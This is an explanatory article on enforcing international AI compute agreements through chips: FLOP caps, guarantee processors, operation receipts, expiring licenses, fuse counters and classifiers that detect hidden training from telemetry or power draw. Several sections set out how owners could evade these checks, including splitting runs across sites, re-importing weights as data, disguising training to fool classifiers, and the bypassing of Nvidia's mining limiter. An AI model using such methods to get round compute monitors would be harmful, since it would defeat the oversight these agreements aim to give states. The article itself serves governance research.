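# Automatic enforcement of AI agreements through chips: triggers, expiring licenses, appeals and the judgment that remains

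## What it means for a chip to enforce an agreement

Under automatic enforcement of an AI agreement, the chips that train AI models stop, slow down or block a task once it passes an agreed limit, without anyone first having to find that a rule was broken. No international agreement works this way today, but researchers have designed such systems on paper, and commercial chips already contain some of the parts.

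A hypothetical treaty might cap any single training run at 10^26 arithmetic operations. States could enforce it by sending inspectors to data centers to read logs. If an international body then concluded that a run had gone over the cap, other governments could impose sanctions or stop observing the cap themselves. Each step takes time and requires somebody willing to act. Alternatively, manufacturers could build the cap into the chips. A company training on 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach the cap after about 96 days. The chips would then stop executing that run, without anyone having to prove a breach.

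### Chips, training runs and signatures

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, connected by fast links so that many can work on one job.

The most important job here is the training run, the computation that produces an AI model. The chips pass data through the model in batches and slightly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, after each one. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

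A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The total FLOP in a run is the usual measure of its size. In the example, 30,000 chips together perform 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads before it can do anything else. Whoever controls the firmware controls what the chip will run, so firmware is an obvious place to put a limit.

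A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A chip with its maker's public key built in can therefore reject firmware the maker did not sign. Phones use a similar check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the iPhone, which uses on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications.

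In attestation, the chip itself uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity, firmware or current state, so that someone far away can rely on the statement. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a regulator or treaty partner can use attestation from trusted hardware to learn who is running what, where and how much. Attestation does not show whether the result was dangerous. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, limits the chip's role to quantities that hardware can meter: a chip can attest that a particular model used a particular amount of computation, but the question of harm has to be settled elsewhere.

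### Verification, rulesets and discretion

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it can sign statements about them. The same hardware could support different agreements, depending on who receives the information and who can stop a computation.

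Under verification, the chip's owner uses the guarantee processor to produce evidence for others. Each processor records how many operations its chip contributed to a model, the system adds up the records, and the owner releases only the conclusion, such as that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. Verification does not block a larger run. If the owner cannot produce the evidence, other governments have to decide what that means and how to respond. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that those governments would probably respond in part by ceasing to comply themselves.

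A ruleset is a set of limits in the firmware that apply equally to all users. If the hypothetical cap were a rule, the guarantee processors would block any operation that took a run past 10^26. Changing the rule would require new firmware signed by all or a large share of the participating states, so no single government could lift the cap for its own companies.

Discretionary mechanisms give an authority power over a particular user. The main form is the operating license, a signed message that lets a chip work for a limited time. The authority can decline to renew the license for reasons no chip could observe, such as a failed audit or a broken regulation. Petrie and colleagues suggest softening this power with a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that a chip enters when its license expires and that always allows some uses.

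In a middle course called a binding commitment, an owner voluntarily locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock, and lets others check that it is in place. Two rivals could take turns locking a few chips at a time, so neither would have to make a large commitment on trust.

These arrangements are automatic to different degrees, depending on who or what makes the compliance determination, the finding that a particular run did or did not keep to the limit. Under verification, the government or body that receives the evidence makes it. With an operating license, the authority makes it when it grants or withholds the next license, and the chip checks only a signature and an expiry condition. A ruleset is the only arrangement in which the hardware itself makes the determination. An early memo on the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*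 (2024), says the on-device processor should be capable of "making its compliance determinations" from information about the code and its context. Even then, the people who write the firmware decide what counts as one run and which operations to include, and they do so before seeing the case.

### Why proponents want enforcement in the chip

Rival states might accept a neutral inspector that entered their data centers, reported only whether they had complied, and perhaps enforced the rules, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with that job. They propose the guarantee processor as a substitute, with an open-source design that every side's engineers can examine. This shifts the problem of trust more than it solves it, since each side must now trust the factories and supply chains that produce the device. But engineers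 who distrust one another can examine a design together, which is harder to do with an inspectorate.

The second attraction is that a chip can prevent a violation, whereas law mostly works by punishing people afterwards. The 2024 memo argues that an AI catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless. Petrie and colleagues add that deterrence fails against terrorists who do not care about punishment and against states strong enough to resist it. A chip that blocks the run does not depend on the violator fearing punishment.

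Proponents also expect on-chip enforcement to be fast. CNAS contrasts on-chip mechanisms with "slow and complex structures" such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. New firmware could carry a revised rule to every chip, and Petrie and colleagues imagine mandatory updates about every three months. This would speed up carrying out a decision, but the states that must sign an update would still have to agree on its content, which the hardware does not speed up.

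Claims about the privacy benefits have become more modest. The 2024 memo held that local checking would remove the need for chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible, at least for early devices. Nobody could justify that much trust in hardware without a record of wide use, so inspectors would have to check the devices occasionally, and they would need a register of who owns them and where they are. A developer could still prove that a run stayed under the cap without showing anyone its code, data or weights.

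It is unclear whether a ruleset would also make an agreement last longer. It prevents a government from walking out overnight, which guards against a sudden collapse into a race, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement resting on verification would probably be more stable. Under a verification agreement, a side that detects cheating can drop its own restraint at once. If one side instead secretly learns to defeat the chips' rules, the other remains bound by its own hardware until it can do the same, and the cheater could meanwhile refuse to sign any change to the rules.

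Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs shows why the delay matters. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and the first to defect wins three times in four. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth zero (a simplification of the model), defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before any allowance for catastrophe. A chance of catastrophe of about 11 percent lowers that to 1 and removes the incentive to defect; they speak of 10 percent or more. If the other bloc's locked chips raise the defector's chance of winning to nine in ten, the perceived risk must exceed about 26 percent before staying in the agreement becomes the better choice. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a designer should worry about how long the honest side stays bound after the other has escaped.

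### What published proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement. Four come with numerical limits of their own:

- Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*
- Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*
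- Miotti and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path*
- Aguirre (2025), *Keep the Future Human*

The other four concentrate on how to check compliance:

- Wasil and colleagues (2024), *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*
- Harack and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*
- Baker and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*
- Scher and Thiergart (2025), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*

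In the table, a kill switch disables chips, and offline licensing uses an expiring license that a chip can check without a network connection. Bandwidth limits restrict how fast chips exchange data, which makes it harder to join them into one large cluster. Prior approval means an authority must authorize a training run before it starts.

| Proposal | Kill switches | Offline licensing | Bandwidth limits | Prior approval of training |
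|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | yes | yes | – |
| Scher and colleagues | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | yes | – | – | yes |
| Aguirre | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Harack and colleagues | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Baker and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | yes | – |

None of the eight proposals contains all four mechanisms. Bandwidth limits are the most common, appearing in five, and are the only one of the four that naturally works as a ruleset, applying equally to everyone without an official's involvement. Licenses and prior approvals need an authority to grant them, and a kill switch needs somebody to use it unless it takes effect when a license expires. Seven of the proposals (all but Aguirre's) also include on-site inspectors, so hardware enforcement mostly appears as an addition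 to human inspection. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, states gather the chips in monitored facilities where, as a last resort, an operator can cut the power without relying on the chips themselves.

The comparison has no category for a chip that counts operations and stops at a total, which is the mechanism closest to the invented cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such a mechanism, in the form of tamper-proof caps that halt execution at a set number of FLOP.

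### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

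Ansari rates on-chip metering of FLOP, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". Bandwidth limits built into chips get the lower rating of speculative, although limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip are rated near-term. A cryptographic lock that several governments must open together before a training run can begin is also speculative, and nobody has built a prototype. The measures states can deploy now are mostly older and more administrative: physical inspection, export controls, reporting rules, and cloud companies' power to refuse customers. Ansari used published sources and took the more cautious view where they disagreed, so the ratings would not reflect unpublished work inside chip companies.

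The components needed for enforcement by chips are more developed than the complete mechanisms. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware, produces attestation reports and contains counters that track FLOP. However, Nvidia designed these protections for cloud customers, who share machines they do not own, and they do not protect against an owner who physically attacks the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that existing secure hardware already supplies several of the functions that governance would need, but that full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware.

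CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari allows another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. The 2024 memo set a more optimistic goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In Ansari's ratings, made a few months after that date, the central mechanisms still lack convincing prototypes.

Legislation has moved toward tracking chips sooner than toward stopping them. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a US congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track exported chips and to prevent chips without a proper export license from booting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor, concentrates on location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due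 process and leaves performance throttling to a later feasibility study. Even tracking has met resistance from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. In mid-November 2026 the act was still a bill, one of three on chip security that the Senate might fold into its annual defense legislation.

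## Choosing what to measure: what one chip can see of a training run

A cap on training applies to a whole run, but the hardware meant to enforce it sits inside single chips. When the example run reaches the cap of 10^26 FLOP, each of its 30,000 chips has performed about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Each chip would have performed the same amount if the owner had instead split the chips into 100 groups of 300, and each group had spent the 96 days training its own model with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. Because a chip's own count is the same in both cases, a designer has to look for other signals or find a way to add up the counts across chips.

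### What a chip can record about itself

| Quantity | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | How much arithmetic it did in that time |
| Operations | How much arithmetic the chip did | Which run the arithmetic belonged to |
| Number precision | Whether the chip worked with long or short numbers | How much the work added to a model's abilities |
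| Memory contents and traffic | The structure of the model, or of the part stored on this chip | The size of the whole run |
| Traffic to other chips | How many neighbors share the job, and in what rhythm | What happens beyond those neighbors |
| Power | How hard the chip is working, and in what rhythm | The number of operations |

Existing chips can measure much of this. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering a hostile owner's chips.

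A cycle counter is the simplest meter, and some license designs use one, but it also counts the cycles a chip spends waiting for data. Counting operations comes closer to measuring what the cap limits, provided everyone agrees on what an operation is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes the operations the silicon executes from those the training method strictly requires. Developers often make chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a hardware counter can show a higher total than the developer's estimate of the run.

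Precision causes a larger discrepancy. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. FLOP counts only floating-point operations, so a cap written strictly in FLOP would miss the integer ones. A 2023 US executive order closed this gap by applying its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations to integer operations too. Whoever writes a chip's firmware would still have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

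A chip's memory and network traffic give more information about the kind of work it is doing. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne explain that a guarantee processor with direct access to the chip's memory could check claims about a model's architecture and take snapshots for auditors. Traffic between chips is useful evidence of scale, because training the most advanced models depends on fast communication, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Combining several of these measurements makes cheating harder, since an attacker must falsify all of them consistently.

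### Adding up the counts across chips

Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result passed between chips. The receipt would record which devices produced the result and how many operations each contributed. Guarantee processors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers an untrained model starts with, and so calculate the total number of operations used to produce the finished weights.

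Simple addition would give the wrong total, because chips in a training run constantly send results back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another chip, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it arrives at 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. Their solution is to keep a separate count for every source:

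1. The owner switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a new session identifier for the chip, with a count of zero.
2. The processor keeps a log with one line per source, giving the source's identifier and the highest count received for it so far.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor sends the whole log with it.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log. For sources already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

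In the example, the first chip's log would then show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner, which gives the correct sum. The log also distinguishes the two cases at the start of this section. It lists 300 sources and a total of 10^24 FLOP for a group of 300 chips, and 30,000 sources and 10^26 FLOP for the single large run. The guarantee processors could also use these totals to refuse to merge two models that had each used 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

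The log is also small. Each chip's entry takes about 28 bytes, so 30,000 chips need less than a megabyte. A description of every calculation in the run would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 10 kilobytes per second per chip, which comes to 300 megabytes per second for the 30,000 chips in the example. Totaling operations is therefore much easier than checking how a developer trained the model.

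The method counts every operation that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. A chip that moves to a new job without a restart keeps its old count, so careless scheduling could push a small run over the cap. The method can also undercount, because it omits work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts at generating training text.

Data from outside creates a more serious gap. A developer could train a model up to the cap, export the weights, and reload them as ordinary training data, which would restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data and sign a digital fingerprint of the whole, which the chips would require. Alternatively, the chips could accept unexplained data only after a delay. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP in steps of 10^26 would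 need at least 30 months. On the example's 30,000 chips, the computing alone would take about 32 months, so the delay would roughly double the time. For a developer with ten times as many chips, the computing would take little more than three months and the delay would be the main obstacle.

Small amounts of data could enter freely if the log recorded them. But a model downloaded from the internet is too large for that exception, and if somebody trained it on chips without guarantee processors, it can't be traced back to random starting weights. The designer must then either accept the publisher's statement of how much computation the model took or treat the model as unexplained data.

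### Accounting for all the work in a data center

A receipt shows what went into one model, but not whether the owner has another, larger one. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to rule this out, called compute accounting. The owner produces receipts for all the work its chips have done, and shows that none of it contributed to a run above the cap and that the total matches the data center's capacity. If the 30,000 chips could have performed 10^26 FLOP in 96 days and the receipts cover only 7 × 10^25, the owner has to explain the remaining 3 × 10^25. The guarantee processors could confirm that some chips were idle or switched off.

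This would expose a false statement that ordinary bookkeeping might miss. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a facility to answer users' requests and 20 percent to train models, while using all of it for one training run. The method depends on a complete register of chips, since work on an unregistered chip would not appear in the accounts. It also depends on a realistic figure for capacity. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, five times the useful rate assumed in the example, so auditors would have to decide how much of the difference was waiting time and how much might be hidden work.

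A power meter outside the chip offers a partial check, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation on A100 chips varied about 13-fold with number format alone. An inspector with only a power meter and confirmation of the declared work's format could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. That is a theoretical worst case, but when they staged a deception, they hid computation equal to 41 percent of capacity without raising the energy total.

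Rerunning the declared work on the inspector's own chips lowers the worst case to 34 percent, but only if the inspector knows the monitored chip's clock speed, and no deployable method can yet provide it. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower the worst case to about 6 percent. Power data can therefore support an account built from receipts but cannot replace one.

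### Recognizing a workload: the mining limiter

A chip could try to recognize a forbidden kind of work from the pattern of its own activity instead of adding up counts. Nvidia has sold a graphics card that did this. In early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards intended for video games, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Nobody reviewed individual cases, and games ran at full speed.

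The algorithm was an unusually easy target. It was public, it used memory in a distinctive way, and miners could not alter the calculation because the Ethereum network would have rejected their results. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) checked one another so that users could not remove the limiter. Yet within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that disabled the limiter in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Nvidia revised the limiter for later cards, but by August 2021 mining software had recovered about 70 percent of normal speed on them, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

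The limiter shows that a mass-market chip can recognize a workload and throttle itself. It also shows two ways this control can fail: the manufacturer can sign the wrong software, and users can experiment on their own hardware until they find a way around the limit. AI training is harder to recognize than mining because a developer can rearrange the calculation in many ways and still get a useful model. But a large training run is also harder to hide, because the developer has to disguise thousands of cooperating chips at once, whereas a miner could defeat the limiter one card at a time.

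### How well classifiers recognize training

Research in 2026 has directly tested methods for recognizing AI training, mostly against deliberate attempts to disguise it. Training differs physically from inference, the use of a finished model. Each training step runs data forward through the model, works backward to calculate how the weights should change, and then updates them. Inference runs only the forward pass, which takes about half as much computation as the backward pass.

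*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering, on nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work. If that false-flag rate applied to every 30-second stretch, a chip that never trained anything would raise about 88 false flags a day, so a practical system would have to combine results from many stretches before acting.

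Over five rounds, they invented disguises and retrained the classifier, each time testing it on a kind of disguise it had not yet encountered. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent over all the disguises, and 95.2 percent without the hardest ones, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. Accuracy against those was between 43 and 87 percent. Disguised training was easier to detect when spread over several chips, at 99.6 percent or better, partly because the traffic between chips revealed it. All these results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, which on current chips pass through software that the owner controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that remain usable when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. Its measurements of timing and memory delays revealed patterns of use, a weaker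 result than identifying a training run.

A separate sensor can monitor a chip without relying on the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training, each time testing the classifier on one disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that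 detects the short dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

This kind of probe sits outside the chip, but the approach could also work inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype of a guarantee processor that relies on detailed power measurements.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an owner had declared and flagged anything different, instead of teaching a detector to recognize training. On one H200 with a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, disguised or not. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But less than half an hour of that was active inference,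 so the true rate of false alarms under load could be several per hour.

The detector depends on the quality of the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of the best-hidden training, and its behavior on declared work didn't reveal the fault. An alarm also shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which might be a harmless simulation.

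The evidence at the level of a whole facility comes from simulation. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power draw pulses regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, varying the work in this way raised the computation needed to train a model by 93 to 267 percent. Some permitted work, including large batches of inference, produces a similar pulse.

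The size of the power load is less informative. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish them from other industrial users.

Even a perfect classifier could not establish a violation just by recognizing that a chip is training, because the cap permits training below 10^26 FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where small runs are legal, their method would detect those too, without showing how large each one is. Petrie and Aarne observe that an owner who can study a classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes, but that keeping the classifier secret conflicts with the open design rival states would need in order to trust it. They suggest storing logs and checking them again with later classifiers. That could deter an owner who fears discovery, but it would not stop a run in progress, which is the purpose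 of automatic enforcement. Receipts are therefore a better basis for enforcing a cap on total operations, and classifiers are more useful for finding work that the receipts omit.

### What stays invisible

A chip cannot detect the purpose of a calculation. The same operations on the same hardware could train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattacks. Training data might offer clues, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet define most safety properties precisely enough for a device to check them, especially when the owner is trying to deceive it.

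A chip also cannot identify who benefits from a training run. It can attest to its own identity, but a cloud company may own it, a second firm may rent it, and a third may receive the model. Ansari describes rules that would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identity, ownership and stated purpose, as banks do. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, none of which would know the total.

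Chips can also miss the parts of a run that lie outside their own network. Suppose a developer spreads the example run over ten sites with 3,000 chips each. After 96 days, each site has performed 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. If all the chips have guarantee processors and exchange their logs, the recorded total is still 10^26. But if the sites exchange occasional updates through ordinary computers that strip out the logs, each site appears to be a separate, permitted run that sometimes receives outside data. Petrie and Aarne think that delaying such data by even a few seconds could seriously slow a split run. This protection weakens as developers learn to train with less frequent communication. Monitoring the internet connection would add little because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network.

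Designers can partly compensate for this with conservative thresholds. If the chips at each site stopped at 10^25 FLOP unless the owner explained all incoming data, ten sites could not secretly exceed 10^26 together, though eleven could. But an honest developer with a single run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would also have to stop and explain its incoming data.

Reporting can fill other gaps. Ansari cites a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without inspecting code or data. The example run uses about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at one-tenth of that would come after about 7 million, or within ten days if one company hosted the whole run. A report can also include the customer's name and purpose, which the chip's counters can't record, but a person has to check whether this information is true.

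## Building a license that runs out

Once a designer has chosen what to measure, the chip needs a way to stop. The most obvious one, a remote off-switch, works only if the chip receives a signed shutdown order from an authority. The owner controls the building, the cables and the computers around the chip, and can unplug the network or filter out the order. The chips that an authority would most want to stop are probably shielded, disconnected and in unknown locations, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to such chips.

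A chip with an expiring license works only until the license runs out. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. The owner can still block every message, but doing so now leads to a shutdown instead of preventing one, because the chip needs a new license to keep running. Only the holder of the authority's secret key can sign that license.

A student project at Princeton shows how awkward it can be to deliver a stop signal. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a kill switch for two small graphics processors, written in the kind of code engineers use to make chips. The circuit checks the data going to memory for an encrypted 64-byte stop order, and in tests it accepted genuine orders and rejected repeated ones. Forzani also tried hiding the order in ordinary English sentences, but a statistical test of the language could detect them, and anyone who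 can detect the order can keep it from reaching the chip.

### The outlines of January 2024

Two reports outlined licenses for AI chips in the same month. In one, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, divided the mechanism into a license, a meter that tracks the chip's work, and a throttle that slows the chip when it has no valid license. According to Ansari, a chip under this scheme would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expired.

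In their CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where the rules required one, its license were up to date. They compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. They also suggested starting with a version implemented in firmware, for chips exported to places where smuggling was likely, while engineers worked on the hardware.

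### A license in firmware

Both reports surveyed several mechanisms and left the details of a license open. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The license is a small file with four parts:

- the identity number of one chip
- a license number, which rises with each new license
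- an allowance of clock cycles
- the regulator's signature on the other three parts

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that sets a processor's pace. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because the aim was to switch whole chips on or off rather than regulate what they compute.

When the chip starts, it first checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware is not an old version without licensing. After that:

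1. The firmware searches the chip's long-term memory for a license.
2. It checks that the identity number matches the chip, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is plausible (not negative, for instance), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests a license and performs no computations.
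4. If a license passes, the firmware permanently records its number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the license number prevents an owner from using it twice on the same chip. In the fourth step, the firmware records the license number before it adds the allowance. If the order were reversed, an owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the license again. An owner can store several licenses on a chip so that the chip moves from one to the next without a pause.

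Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.8 GHz goes through 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the license lasts about 6.4 days.

For the 96-day run that reaches the cap of 10^26 FLOP, each chip would need 15 such licenses. Each round of licenses lets the 30,000 chips perform about 6.7 × 10^24 useful operations. A regulator could therefore limit the total by refusing to sign a sixteenth round, but only very roughly, because the same chips could reach 10^26 operations in three rounds at the H100's peak 8-bit rate. The refusal would also stop a hundred small, permitted runs just as it would stop one large run, so the regulator would have to combine the licenses with receipts to enforce the cap itself.

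Al Ramiah and colleagues would state the allowance in FLOP instead of cycles, but each chip would still count only its own operations. They expect manufacturers to build the feature into future hardware only if a regulation or treaty requires it.

The firmware design also depends on two secret keys. The regulator signs the licenses, but the manufacturer signs the firmware that checks them, and could replace the regulator's key or omit the check. The manufacturer could also make such a change by accident, much as Nvidia did when it released a driver that disabled its mining limiter. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single faulty release indefinitely on chips they had not updated since. A later release can permanently block the faulty version, but only on chips that install it.

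### How memory limits the number of licenses

To reject used licenses, the chip needs a record that the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is inadequate because an owner could copy its contents, use a license, and restore the old copy so that the chip accepts the license again. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

Petrie suggests using spare fuses instead. Fuses are tiny elements that the chip can permanently change, or "burn", and many chips already use them to record the oldest firmware version they may load. In the simplest way of counting with fuses, described by O'Gara and colleagues, the chip burns one more for every license, so the count can only rise.

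Fuses are scarce, which limits how short each license can be. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare, but could not establish the number for Nvidia's H100 from public documents. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years, each license has to last about 18 days, or six months if it has ten. Licenses of 6.4 days, as in Petrie's example, would use up about 284 fuses over the same five years.

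A longer license delays the effect of a refusal. Suppose a regulator decides to stop the example run just after issuing licenses for 18 days. The chips can still perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, almost a fifth of the cap. A six-month license would outlast the entire run.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because the meter loses its remaining allowance when the chip loses power and the burned fuse can't be reused. If a chip with 18-day licenses lost power every nine days, it would use up 100 fuses in about two and a half years. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count in flash memory every hour and using a small store of electricity to save the last value when the power fails. This would preserve nearly all of the allowance, but the flash memory would need protection against the copying trick.

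Petrie also describes a design for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it creates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that request. An old reply won't work because it contains the wrong number, so the chip doesn't have to remember which licenses it has used. However, the chip must now send a message out and receive a reply before it can start. Petrie's next design makes this exchange the normal procedure.

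### Thousands of locks on one chip

The 2025 design moves the license check from the firmware into the chip's circuits, where manufacturers would repeat it thousands of times. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data packets, so the calculation fails if a block stops. The main reason for having so many blocks is that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip's work.

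Every block runs through the same procedure independently:

1. When the power comes on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random number of 128 bits, which the chip sends to the authorizer, normally through the owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
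5. It subtracts one for every operation it performs, and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

Cryptographers call a number that is used only once a nonce. The random numbers used here are very unlikely to repeat. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block received two licenses a day, authorizers would issue about 36 trillion licenses in five years. The chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would then be about one in 10^25.

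Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Nearly all of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. The layout would be the difficult part, because engineers would have to fit the blocks among circuits with very tight timing and make sure that no useful path through the chip avoids them. A flaw in the blocks could also halt a chip whose owner had a valid license.

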